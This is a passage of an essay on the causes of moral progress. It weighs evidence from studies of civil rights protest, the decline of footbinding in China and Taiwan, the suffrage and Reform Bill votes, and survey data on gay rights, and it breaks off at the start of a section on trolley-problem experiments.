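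The evidence about beliefs is less encouraging. In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle was still mocking freed people in the West Indies for eating pumpkins when they could have been cutting cane. Emancipation had shown what they would choose, but a hostile observer like Carlyle could still treat that choice as a defect of character.

### Civil rights protest in the United States

Researchers know more about public opinion in the twentieth century because they have surveys and detailed voting records. In Anderson's account, Southern officials in the civil rights era were happy to hold talks that changed nothing. Boycotts, strikes and blocked streets forced them to act. Television also showed people in the North how violently the South enforced segregation. Northern companies began to worry about their reputations and pressed their Southern department stores to desegregate. The companies may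 have acted only to protect their business, even if viewers learned something from the protests.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared violent and nonviolent Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5%. Peaceful protest also brought civil rights more attention in the press and in Congress, especially when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and disorder.

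Wasow studied the unrest that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, using rainfall as an instrumental variable because rain keeps people off the streets. He estimates that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide, and the estimate depends on April rain having no other effect on how people voted in November. Votes are also an indirect measure of moral belief, since a white voter could want the police to restore order and still think segregation wrong.

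Soumyajit Mazumder studied attitudes more directly in *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (2018), using surveys of more than 150,000 people taken decades after the protests. White people in counties that had seen civil rights protests showed less racial resentment and were more likely to support affirmative action. If the protests caused this difference, their effect lasted decades. But organisers did not choose places at random, and local white people may already have been less hostile there. Liberal newcomers may also have moved to those counties since. Surveys of the same people before and after a protest would separate these explanations much better.

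### Contention for bad causes

People can also use strikes, boycotts and riots to defend or create an injustice. In the 1950s, for example, white segregationists in the South organised economic reprisals against Black families who tried to send their children to white schools. The reprisals delayed desegregation for years in many districts.

Anderson can answer that the segregationists were defending their own power, and that her theory explains why we should distrust their judgment. This answer is reasonable because we can often tell who holds power over whom before we agree on what is right, as with slavery, where it was clear who owned whom.

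Anderson's account, which treats people's resistance to an arrangement as evidence against it, works less well when one weak group acts against another. White workers in California in the 1870s had real grievances against employers and little power over them. They held mass meetings and boycotted goods made by Chinese workers, and their agitation helped bring about the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. If resistance is evidence, their refusal to work alongside Chinese immigrants should count too. We can discount it only by judging their demand unreasonable, but resistance was supposed to help us make that kind of moral judgment. The account also offers little to those who can't protest for themselves, such as animals and young children.

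### When resistance teaches

People are most likely to learn from resistance when it gives them information they lacked and they have little to lose by accepting it. A television viewer in Chicago who saw police attack peaceful marchers met both conditions. The owner of a boycotted shop in Alabama did not, and he could save his business by serving Black customers without changing his mind about them.

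The way people protest can affect what others learn. Anderson (2022) says in *Can We Talk?* that people who hear every complaint as an attack on their group will resist the facts to avoid shame. She does not think blame is always wrong, but she recommends other ways of raising moral concerns. This complicates her earlier argument, since a protest that nobody can ignore will often feel like an accusation.

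If resistance only makes a practice harder or riskier to continue, people can be expected to return to it once it is safe, as Napoleon's government did with slavery in Guadeloupe. If they have learned that the practice is wrong, the change should outlast the pressure and extend to people who never faced it. By this standard, Mazumder's surveys are better evidence of learning than the votes Leon-Ablan studied, despite doubts about what caused the pattern in the surveys.

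Making a practice harder to maintain can still lead to learning later, by forcing people to try an arrangement they would never have chosen. Condorcet had predicted that sudden freedom would bring revenge and banditry. When apprenticeship ended in Jamaica on 1 August 1838, the freed people celebrated peacefully, many of them in church. People in Britain who had opposed emancipation for fear of a massacre could now see that they had been wrong, but planters who had lost their workforce were more inclined to complain about the price of labour.

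## Interviews and records: why footbinding ended

Footbinding harmed small children, who could not strike, petition or revolt, though many fought it at home. In the early 1990s, researchers asked elderly women in Sichuan province how they had felt as girls about having their feet bound. Of the 3,302 who answered, 44% said they had resisted and 20% said they had agreed, according to *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), by the anthropologist Melissa Brown and three colleagues. One woman resisted until she was fifteen, when her mother gave up. Girls had presumably been resisting for centuries, so their resistance alone does not explain why mothers eventually stopped binding their daughters' feet.

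### The practice and the speed of its end

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night until it set at about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it. A milder form folded the toes but left the arch unbroken. The custom probably started among palace dancers around the tenth century and slowly spread to lower social classes. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates roughly guess that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone.

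In many places footbinding ended within a generation, but the dates varied widely from place to place. The best-known figures come from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing. According to Big Think's *How to Change Society*, 99% of the women born there before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did. Because these figures go by year of birth, binding may have continued into the early 1920s, though Mackie writes as if it had vanished by 1919.

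Other parts of northern China changed later. In most of the eleven northern counties that Brown and her colleagues studied, more than 65% of women born in the late 1920s had had their feet bound. Among those born five years later, the share was half or less in every county but one. In Luliang, in the south-western province of Yunnan, the share was still above 80% for women born in the early 1940s.

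Footbinding declined even faster in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. Among the Hoklo, the island's largest ethnic group, the share of women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920 (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021, *Sweet Unbinding*).

### Mackie's convention account

Mackie thinks footbinding lasted because it was a convention, a practice that each person follows because everyone else does. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. As long as other families bound their daughters' feet, even a mother who hated the practice risked her daughter's chances of marriage if she refused. Mackie compares this to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

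Families could abandon footbinding if a group of them stopped together. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it ensured that the daughters would have men to marry. Chinese reformers took up the idea, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

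Suppose a family belongs to a marriage market with 100 other families, and each choice gets a score that combines the daughter's marriage prospects with her health. The numbers are invented, but they follow the shape of Mackie's diagram.

| Other families that have stopped | Bind | Don't bind | Bind, after a campaign | Don't bind, after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 | −10 | −20 |
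| 20 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 80 |

If no other family has stopped binding, binding scores 0 and natural feet score −30, so the family binds. Once 30 families have stopped, natural feet score 0, the same as binding did when everyone bound, so a pledge group larger than 30 leaves its members better off than before. But when 30 have stopped, families outside the group still do better by binding (15 against 0), partly because bound feet are now rarer and give a daughter more of an advantage. Beyond the tipping point of 60 families, natural feet score higher for everyone, and each family that stops gives the next one more reason to stop.

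Now suppose the 30 families persuade their neighbours that binding is worse, and natural feet better, than they had thought. In the table, this takes 10 points from binding and adds 10 to natural feet. The tipping point drops from 60 families to 20. Since 30 families have already stopped, the rest now do better by stopping too.

Mackie's model doesn't support his claim that any temptation to break the pledge disappears once the group is big enough to benefit its members. Before the campaign, a member of the group of 30 could still gain by secretly binding a daughter's feet, so the group would have depended on the shame of breaking a public promise.

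In Mackie's account, argument played a smaller part than reformers might have liked. Confucian teaching forbade mutilating the body, so a consistency argument against footbinding had been available for centuries, but a mother could accept it and still bind her daughter's feet. Persuasion helped by lowering the tipping point, but families also needed the pledge before it was safe to act on what they believed.

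### A national disgrace

Reformers also told educated Chinese that footbinding made their country look ridiculous. In 1898 the leading reformers Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao persuaded the emperor to ban footbinding. They argued that the practice shamed China before the West and weakened the country by keeping women from useful work. The court soon withdrew the ban but later restored it. Appiah thinks a change in the code of honour ended duelling, and he explains the end of footbinding similarly.

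Concern for China's honour explains the timing better than arguments about pain do, because those arguments were old and foreign powers had only recently begun to humiliate China. This explanation is most convincing for officials and educated families, who knew and cared what foreigners thought. It is much less convincing for Luliang, where most mothers were still binding their daughters' feet in the 1940s.

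The reformers were also wrong to think that women with bound feet didn't work. Liang described these women as parasites, and this became the standard view. Some of the women believed it themselves. One made thread all day but didn't count it as work, telling her interviewer that she "spun, didn't work, didn't walk."

### Girls' handwork

An eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi province told Bossen and Gates that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, saying that otherwise no family would want her as a daughter-in-law. Her mother then made her walk home and sit down to spin. The daughter later earned money by spinning for other people. Although her mother gave marriage as the reason for the binding, the result was that she stayed indoors and made thread.

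Bossen and Gates think the work was the more important reason. In their view, binding kept young girls sitting at tasks that helped support the family. When factories began selling cheaper yarn and cloth, the girls' work lost value and families had less reason to bind.

To test this, Bossen and Gates surveyed elderly village women in eight provinces about their childhoods. The odds of having had bound feet were 2.1 times as high for girls who did handwork for income as for girls who did not. In the separate Sichuan survey, the ratio was about 2.5. Families also kept starting new bindings for about five years longer where girls earned money from textiles.

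*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed mostly the same data and found a smaller difference. Girls who made goods for sale, wages or exchange were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had bound feet in eleven provinces, and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Part of the gap arises because odds ratios look larger than ratios of probabilities. If half of the girls without paid work had bound feet, an odds ratio of 2.1 would mean that about 68% of the girls with paid work did, 1.36 times the share. The paper also adjusted for differences such as county, year of birth and family wealth, which probably accounts for some of the rest.

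Outside Sichuan, the link with paid handwork was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They suggest this is because different crafts mattered in different regions. Whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a much stronger predictor than whether the girl did paid work.

Girls with bound feet spun no more thread per day than other girls, which is a bigger problem for the theory. If mothers bound their daughters' feet to get more work out of them, girls with bound feet should have spun more, though only 137 women gave enough information to test this. Perhaps binding did not make girls more productive, but families lost less work by it if their daughters worked sitting down. Mackie takes roughly this view. He replied to Gates's early results that families weighed a better marriage against the need for heavy labour, so her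 data could fit his theory too.

A link between spinning and bound feet doesn't prove that the collapse of hand-spinning ended the custom. For evidence that it did, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips rely on what traders and village women remembered. In some markets raw cotton came to cost more than homespun thread, which made spinning pointless. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the date factory yarn reached each village with the date binding stopped there.

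### Whether binding improved a girl's marriage

Mackie's account depends on parents' belief that daughters needed bound feet to marry. In the village surveys, 99% of the women had married, although only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had their feet bound. Brown and her colleagues compared the land, houses and draft animals of each woman's parents with those of her husband's family. Outside Sichuan, they found no general sign that women with bound feet married into wealthier households.

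A false belief can still sustain a convention if nobody dares to test it, as Mackie allows. But in many of these villages some families had stopped binding, and their neighbours could see that the daughters still found husbands. In most regions, only about 35% of the women who had ever had bound feet still had them when they married, which is also odd if binding was for the marriage market. Land and oxen, however, are a crude measure of a good marriage, because they leave out whether the husband was kind or the mother-in-law reasonable.

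Evidence from Taiwan supports Mackie. The Hakka, a smaller Chinese group there than the Hoklo, did not bind their daughters' feet and often married Hoklo. Cheng and colleagues report that 77.5% of Hoklo women had bound feet in districts with almost no Hakka, and 34.6% did where Hakka made up more than 40% of the population. The Hakka were in effect an unorganised pledge society, since their sons would marry women with natural feet. Across villages, binding among the Hoklo dropped sharply once the Hakka share passed about 6%, which looks like a tipping point. But the Hoklo may also have copied their neighbours, or those who cared less about binding may have been more willing to live near Hakka.

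In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) try to combine the marriage and work explanations of footbinding. From the Song dynasty onwards, a clever man of modest birth could rise by passing the civil service exams, but a woman could rise only by marrying such a man. Fan and Wu argue that this made women compete harder for husbands, and that bound feet were one way of competing. Footbinding was about 17 percentage points more common in counties where the exam quota was one standard deviation larger. It was about 6 points less common in counties better suited to rice than to wheat, because rice needed more field work from women.

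These results concern the spread of footbinding more than its end. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Conversable Economist's *some economics of foot binding* (2019), attributes the decline to the abolition of the exams in 1905, new opportunities for girls and the mechanisation of cotton textiles. But the exams ended everywhere at once, and some villages kept binding for another forty years, so the abolition of the exams can't explain why villages stopped at different times.

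### Sugar and the police power of the state in Taiwan

From 1895, Japanese officials in Taiwan used newspapers, schools and local societies to campaign against footbinding. The campaign seems to have prevented many new bindings. In 1905, 55% of girls aged 11 to 15 had bound feet, compared with at least 75% of women over 25. But fewer than 1% of the women who had ever had bound feet had taken the bandages off by then, compared with 63% by 1915.

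Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this change to sugar cane. Cane took five times as many days of women's labour as the same area of rice, and planting expanded rapidly after 1905. More women unbound their feet in townships where cane spread fastest. But farmers chose their own crops, and less traditional families might have been more willing both to grow cane and to give up binding. To account for this, Cheng and colleagues used railways that carried only cane as an instrumental variable. They estimate that an increase of about 11 percentage points in the share of land under cane raised the share of women who had unbound their feet by 19 points.

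The obvious alternative explanation is coercion, since the government banned footbinding in 1915. Conlon (2024) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* that around 63% of women with bound feet then had to unbind them. Cheng and colleagues say that adults could keep their feet bound, and that the same 63% unbound them mainly in response to work. The ban can't easily explain why cane townships changed more than others, unless officials were stricter there. But the sugar study compares townships with one another, so it doesn't show how much of the island-wide change was due to the law.

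John Robert Shepherd used the same colonial censuses and came to doubt explanations based on work. His book, which Cheung (2019) reviews in *Bound for better things?*, argues that footbinding was a fashion women followed to avoid ridicule and loss of status. Dry farming is easier than wet farming with bound feet, but the dry-farming areas of Taiwan did not have more footbinding.

### Reformers' records and villagers' memories

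The case for the campaigns rests largely on what reformers wrote. Their societies left membership figures, pamphlets and petitions. Around 1930 only about 1% of rural women could read well enough to understand a letter, and few of them left any account of why they stopped binding. A historian who relies on documents will therefore find much about the campaigns and very little about economic causes such as the price of thread. Even with 300,000 members, the societies included fewer than one in a thousand people in China.

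The interviews correct some of this bias. Gates's respondents almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that women who had heard of a ban when they were girls were just as likely to have had bound feet as women who hadn't.

But the women were remembering events from at least half a century earlier, when they were children and their mothers made the decision. A mother might have known about a ban and never mentioned it to her daughter. The interviewers also asked in detail about spinning and weaving, so they were certain to learn more about work than about shame. They went to inland villages because few women with bound feet were still alive in the coastal cities where the campaigns had been strongest.

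The campaigns probably had little direct effect on these villages. The loss of handwork is a better explanation there, though the evidence for it is modest. In the coastal cities, pledges, national shame and textile mills all appeared within about twenty years, and no existing survey could separate their effects. City fashions may also have reached the villages along the same roads and railways as factory yarn, which would make transport a confounder.

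Anyone who credits a campaign with a moral reform should therefore check whether the practice also ended in places the campaign hardly reached, and what records the people who gave it up would have left. One mother in Shaanxi might have stopped binding her daughter's feet because she had heard that it was shameful, while her neighbour stopped because nobody would buy the thread her own daughter made. Neither mother would appear in a reformer's pamphlet, and in a survey sixty years later both daughters would count as women with natural feet, with no record of why their mothers had stopped. The same problem affects the history of British abolition, since much of what historians know about its supporters' motives comes from the leading campaigners.

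## Votes and opinion surveys: the vote, women's rights and gay rights

The people who met at Seneca Falls, New York, in July 1848 to discuss women's rights printed their reasons, unlike the mothers who stopped binding their daughters' feet, who left almost no record of theirs. Elizabeth Cady Stanton took the Declaration of Independence, which nearly every American professed to admire, and rewrote it as a Declaration of Sentiments, with the claim that "all men and women are created equal." She replaced Thomas Jefferson's list of George III's crimes with a list of what man had done to woman. Nearly 300 people attended, according to the National Constitution Center's *Seneca Falls Declaration*, and 68 women and 32 men signed.

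This is probably the clearest internal critique in the history of moral reform. Americans had justified their revolution by saying that governments need the consent of the governed, and had refused to pay taxes to a Parliament in which they had no seats. Stanton pointed out that single women with property paid taxes to a government they could not vote for. The resolutions in the National Park Service's *Report of the Woman's Rights Convention* contain similar arguments about smaller inconsistencies. People who called it indelicate for a woman to address a public meeting happily watched women perform on the stage or in the circus. Men who credited women with moral superiority seldom let them teach in church.

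One grievance was that women lacked rights held by the most "ignorant and degraded" men, including foreigners. Many readers would have shared that prejudice, so an internal critique can rely on its audience's errors as well as its ideals.

A defender of the existing law could accept Jefferson's principle and say that women were already represented, because their husbands and fathers voted on their behalf. The philosopher James Mill had argued in an encyclopaedia article of the 1820s that men's interests included those of women. Stanton's list of grievances gave factual evidence against this. Under the laws she described, a husband could take his wife's wages, and the rules on custody after a separation were written without regard for her happiness, so men had not been protecting women's interests well.

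The demand for the vote was so radical that even Lucretia Mott, the Quaker who had called the meeting with Stanton, protested against it, according to the National Park Service's *Women's Rights* (2025). The signers said they expected "no small amount of misconception, misrepresentation, and ridicule."

Others had made similar arguments before. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft dedicated *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* to the French politician Talleyrand and told him that if France's new constitution excluded women without first proving that they lacked reason, its defenders would face the charge of "injustice and inconsistency." In 1867 John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son and by then a member of Parliament, proposed replacing the word "man" with "person" in a bill to widen the vote. He lost by 196 votes to 73. Two years later he wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that an opinion rooted in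 feeling "gains rather than loses in stability" when the weight of argument is against it. He thought that people who lose the argument conclude that their feeling must have some deeper ground that the argument did not reach.

### Bentham's unpublished conclusions

Three years before Wollstonecraft's book appeared, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, decided that women should vote. In 1789 he drafted a constitution for France, which he never published, that would have given the vote to every sane adult citizen who could read, "male or female" (De Champs 2022, *The interests of women in Bentham's late constitutional thought*). He answered the usual objections in a few lines, saying that he doubted women were less intelligent than men, that men had domestic duties too, and that if letting women vote seemed ridiculous, excluding them was more so.

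When Bentham publicly backed radical reform in 1817, he conceded in print that he could find no good reason to exclude women from the vote, but called their inclusion "premature" and feared it would bring scorn on the whole plan. He explained himself more fully in an 1823 manuscript, writing that the prejudice against women voters was "too general, and too intense" for any proposal to succeed. The constitutional code he printed in 1830 left women out without giving a reason.

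Some scholars doubt that this was only tactics. Terence Ball thinks Bentham also believed women were inferior, and a printed footnote of 1819 about the "absurdity" of mixing the sexes in an assembly gives some support to this view. De Champs emphasises that Bentham looked for other ways to give women a say. For example, he proposed that when the interests of men and women conflicted in a court case, two of the five lay observers who reported on the judge should be women.

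Bentham was even more cautious about homosexuality. In *Offences Against One's Self*, written around 1785, he argued that England should stop hanging men for sodomy, because the act did not weaken them or threaten marriage or the population. Schofield (2014), who edits Bentham's collected works, says Bentham did not publish his writings on sexual liberty because he feared they would ruin his reputation. Louis Crompton published the essay in 1978 and described it as the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England.

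*Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Bentham as an example to argue that discovering a better moral view and bringing about moral progress are "totally decoupled." One reader replied that such examples show at most that the two are somewhat decoupled. The reply seems right, because Bentham hid his argument and we can't know what effect it would have had if people had read it. His silence is better evidence that fear of ridicule can keep an argument from being heard.

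| Argument | Change in the law | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham's essay on sodomy, about 1785 | England and Wales decriminalise sex between men, 1967 | about 182 |
| Bentham's draft constitution for France, 1789 | French women gain the vote, 1944 | 155 |
| Wollstonecraft's *Vindication*, 1792 | Britain gives many women over 30 the vote, 1918 | 126 |
| Seneca Falls Declaration, 1848 | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 72 |
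| Mill's amendment, 1867 | British women gain the vote on the same terms as men, 1928 | 61 |

The length of the delays depends heavily on the starting point. Harriet Taylor Mill wrote in *Enfranchisement of Women* in 1851 that votes for women were quite new as a subject for public meetings, but not as a question for thinkers. Laws also changed at different speeds. Three months before the Seneca Falls convention, New York had passed a law letting married women own property.

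Bentham's essay on sodomy also shows why a match between an old argument and a later law is little evidence that the argument led to the law. In 1967 Parliament did roughly what Bentham had recommended, but hardly any of the members who voted for it can have read the essay, since Crompton's edition came out in 1978.

### Why members of Parliament widened the vote

Legislators left voting records, so researchers can test what influenced their votes. On 22 March 1831 the House of Commons approved the principle of the first Reform Bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, examined whether the 466 English members who voted feared a revolution, responded to public opinion or expected to gain from the new rules. They measured fear by the number of people who took part in violent unrest in each member's county, and public opinion by petitions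 from his constituency and attendance at peaceful reform meetings in his county. They also allowed for party, because nearly all Whigs supported the bill and most Tories opposed it. The 45 English members who broke with their party were therefore decisive.

When Aidt and Franck analyzed these measures together, petitions and peaceful meetings predicted support for the bill, but riots did not. The protests of 1828–31 did not predict votes on earlier reform bills in 1810 and 1822, which makes it less likely that the places with the most protest had always sent reformers to Parliament.

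The ranking of peaceful pressure above violence is less secure than it sounds, because places that sent many petitions also tended to have urban riots, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Aidt and Franck considered urban violence by itself, they estimated that raising every member's exposure from a fairly low to a fairly high level would have added eight to eleven votes, compared with about ten for the same change in petitions. But when they leave out the eight members for London and its surroundings in the appendix, only petitions still clearly predict votes in the combined analysis.

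Self-interest also mattered. The bill raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144 and gave the vote to tenants whom landowners could influence. County MPs were 27 percentage points more likely than other MPs to support it.

A petition can also change a member's vote without persuading him that the reform is right, because he can see how many of his constituents want it and he needs their support. He may instead take their signatures as a sign that the reform is a good one, which Kumar and May call social proof, but the voting record would look the same.

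*Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) covers the period up to 1918 and uses 300 votes to estimate what share of men each member wanted to enfranchise. In 1839, for example, about 19.4% of men could vote, and the Chartists, a working-class movement, petitioned to extend the vote to nearly all men (about 99%). Basu and colleagues assume that a member who supported the petition wanted a share closer to 99% than to 19.4%, which means above 59.2%. Combining many such votes narrows the range for each member.

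From the 1840s onwards, the share of men that Liberals wanted to enfranchise was more than 50 percentage points higher than the share Conservatives wanted to enfranchise. Members of both parties wanted to enfranchise a smaller share where earnings were more unequal. The preferred share was 9 points lower among Liberals and 13 points lower among Conservatives in a very unequal constituency than in a fairly equal one. Basu and colleagues think this is because poor voters in an unequal place would demand more redistribution, which would alienate the voters a member already had.

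The method assumes each member had one fixed preference for his whole career, so it can't detect gradual persuasion, but it did reveal a sudden change. Members' estimated preferences predicted their votes well until June 1914 and much less well in 1917. Most of the English and Welsh Conservatives who had not supported a bill for universal male suffrage in 1909 supported something close to it in 1917. These were the same men, so the arrival of a younger generation can't explain the change.

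Basu and colleagues attribute the change to the First World War. The government needed conscripts and feared strikes, and after the Russian Revolution of February 1917, excluding working men looked more dangerous. But the war also gave rise to an argument that many people found compelling, that it was inconsistent to ask a man to die for his country and then deny him a vote. The votes of 1917 fit both explanations.

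### What men and parties gained from women's rights

Basu and colleagues leave out votes on women's suffrage because members often treated it as a separate question. John Stuart Mill was much too hopeful when he introduced his amendment and assured the Commons, in *On the Admission of Women to the Electoral Franchise*, that it could "excite no party or class feeling". The political scientist Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians gave women the vote when they faced close competition and expected to win the new votes. Many British Liberals agreed with women's suffrage in principle but feared that a law limited to women with property would mostly create Conservative voters. In 1912 the largest suffragist organisation formed an alliance with the Labour Party, which wanted a wider franchise for both sexes. In France, anticlerical politicians worried that women would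 vote as their priests told them, and the Senate kept blocking women's suffrage between the wars.

Teele's account explains well why legislators who already accepted the argument did nothing for decades. It gives argument an indirect role, because the suffragists who organised the pressure had somehow become convinced. It does not explain what convinced them, and it can't have been the expectation of winning votes, because they were not even allowed to vote.

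Men also gave married women property rights while only men could vote. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt offer an explanation in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009). In their model, a man wants to keep power over his own wife but doesn't want his sons-in-law to have the same power over his daughters. He also wants educated grandchildren, and families spend more on schooling when wives have more say, because mothers in the model care more about children's welfare than fathers do. While education brings little return, he would lose more than he gained by changing the law. As industry makes education more valuable, the gains come to outweigh the losses, and men vote to limit the power of all husbands, including their own.

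England let married women keep their earnings from 1870 and their other property from 1882, around the time schooling was spreading and families were getting smaller. This timing fits the model, but it doesn't show that any member of Parliament supported the laws for the sake of his grandchildren's schooling. Mississippi fits less well, because it passed one of the first American laws on married women's property in 1839, when it was a farming state with few schools, and the law mainly protected a family's slaves from the husband's creditors. The model also doesn't clearly separate interests from sympathy, since a father who wants to protect his daughter from a bad husband is acting partly out of love.

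### What the surveys recorded about gay rights

Pollsters have asked Americans the same question about gay rights every few years, but there are no such surveys of Victorian voters' views on women. In 1973 about seven in ten Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. The share was slightly higher in 1991 but had fallen below half by 2010.

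Support for same-sex marriage rose even more sharply. When Gallup first asked about it in 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise such marriages. Support reached a majority in 2011 and peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. It then slipped to 69% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. Support fell much further among Republicans, from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while 88% of Democrats were in favour. The share of all Americans who called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023, and was still 64% in 2025.

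Britain had an earlier reversal, during the AIDS epidemic. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who said that same-sex relations were always wrong rose from about half in 1983 to 64% in 1987. By 2022, two-thirds said they were not wrong at all. Parliament had decriminalised sex between men in 1967, twenty years before disapproval reached its highest recorded level, so a law can be far ahead of public opinion without quickly changing it.

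These dates count against the Effective Altruism Forum post's suggestion that the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, set off a sexual revolution that liberalised attitudes to gay people. The pill may have helped in the long run, but American disapproval had not fallen at all thirty years later.

### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Suppose a population has 50 older adults, 10 of whom support same-sex marriage, and 50 younger adults, 30 of whom support it. Total support is 40%. Over the next twenty years, 30 of the older adults die and are replaced by 30 new adults, 21 of whom support it. If the survivors keep their views and those who died were typical of their group, the supporters are now 4 of the 20 remaining older adults,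 30 of the original younger group and 21 of the new adults. Replacement alone has raised support to 55%. If a survey finds 75% support, the other 20 points must come mainly from people who changed their minds.

The sociologist Dawn Baunach did this kind of calculation for the United States, where opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 71% in 1988 to 52% in 2006. She attributed about a third of the decline to younger generations replacing older ones and two-thirds to changes of opinion within generations. Many people had therefore changed their minds, which no historian of slavery or duelling can show for a whole population.

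The recent decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage was also much too fast for generational replacement to explain. Some Republicans probably turned against it, but some supporters may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Surveys that question new people each year can't distinguish these possibilities, but a panel survey can because it returns to the same people.

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people who had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage, about 14% of all Americans, to explain why. The most common reason, which 32% gave, was that they knew someone who was gay. Another 25% said they had become more open, thought about it more or grown older. Only 8% mentioned equal rights.

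These answers seem to support expanded sympathy over argument as the explanation, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. Someone who says "my nephew is gay" may also have reasoned from his case to other people's, as Kumar and Campbell's theory predicts, and the survey answer would be the same either way.

### Contact, television and the courts

The share of Americans who say they know a gay person rose from 61% in 1993 to 87% in 2013, according to Pew. People with gay friends and relatives are more supportive of gay rights, but gay people are also more likely to come out to someone they expect to be kind about it, so the support may come first. Using a panel survey to reduce this problem, the sociologist Daniel DellaPosta found that Americans who already had a gay acquaintance in 2006 moved further towards supporting same-sex marriage over the next four years than those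 who had none. This makes simple reverse causation less likely, although a tolerant personality could still lead people both to have gay acquaintances and to change their views.

The AIDS epidemic seems to have hardened opinion in the 1980s, but it may later have helped to soften it by leading more gay people to come out and organise, and so increasing contact. The economists Raquel Fernández, Sahar Parsa and Martina Viarengo found that approval of same-sex relationships rose more after the early 1990s in states that AIDS had hit harder.

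Television could give people who knew nobody gay a kind of contact with gay people. In a 2006 study of 245 university students, Edward Schiappa and two colleagues found less prejudice among those who often watched *Will & Grace*, a comedy with gay main characters. The link was strongest among students with the fewest gay acquaintances. However, prejudiced students may just have avoided the programme.

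Legalising same-sex marriage seems to have had mixed effects on antigay bias. Eugene Ofosu and three colleagues (2019) analysed about a million responses to an online test of bias. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias had already been falling, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards. In states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court did so nationally in 2015, bias rose after the ruling. States chose when to legalise, so a local shift in opinion may have produced both the law and part of the faster decline.

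Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck questioned the same people before and after the 2015 ruling. Afterwards, people saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. A court decision can apparently change people's beliefs about what others think quickly, without persuading them. If that later makes opponents quieter or more willing to conform, the ruling will have spread the new view indirectly.

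A consistency argument had a traceable effect within the court. The five judges in the majority relied on earlier rulings that had protected the right to marry for interracial couples and for prisoners, and found no good reason to treat same-sex couples differently. The chief justice, in dissent, saw a relevant difference because the earlier cases had not changed the definition of marriage as a union of a man and a woman. The argument needed only a five-to-four majority. By then about 60% of Americans already supported same-sex marriage, and the judges had lived through the same social changes as everyone else, so even here the reasoning may have depended on a shift in opinion that had other causes.

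### Why the effect of argument stays hidden

Surveys can show when opinion moved, in which groups, and whether individuals changed their minds, but ordinary trend surveys include almost no questions about the arguments people have heard. An American who opposed same-sex marriage in 2006 and supported it in 2010 may have read a newspaper column about equal treatment, watched a sitcom and learned that a colleague was gay, all in the same year. Even if she remembered the column, she might have read or remembered it because her view had already changed.

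Gay rights campaigners also changed their arguments during these years, from lists of legal benefits to stories about love and commitment. Support was rising before the change and kept rising after it, and campaigners may have chosen the new message because their polls showed that the public was ready for it. Nobody ran a nationwide randomised trial, which would have settled whether the new message increased support.

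## Experiments on whether consistency arguments change minds

Psychologists and political scientists have run many randomised trials of moral arguments, most of them far smaller than a national campaign. They often report effect size as *d*, the difference between the average answers of people who heard the argument and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that a random person who heard the argument would score higher than a random person who didn't about 64% of the time. With a *d* of 0.1, the figure is 53%, compared with 50% if the argument had no effect.

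### Two dilemmas in different orders

The experiments that Kumar and Campbell cite as evidence for consistency reasoning use versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. People rate each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), and most think pushing is worse.

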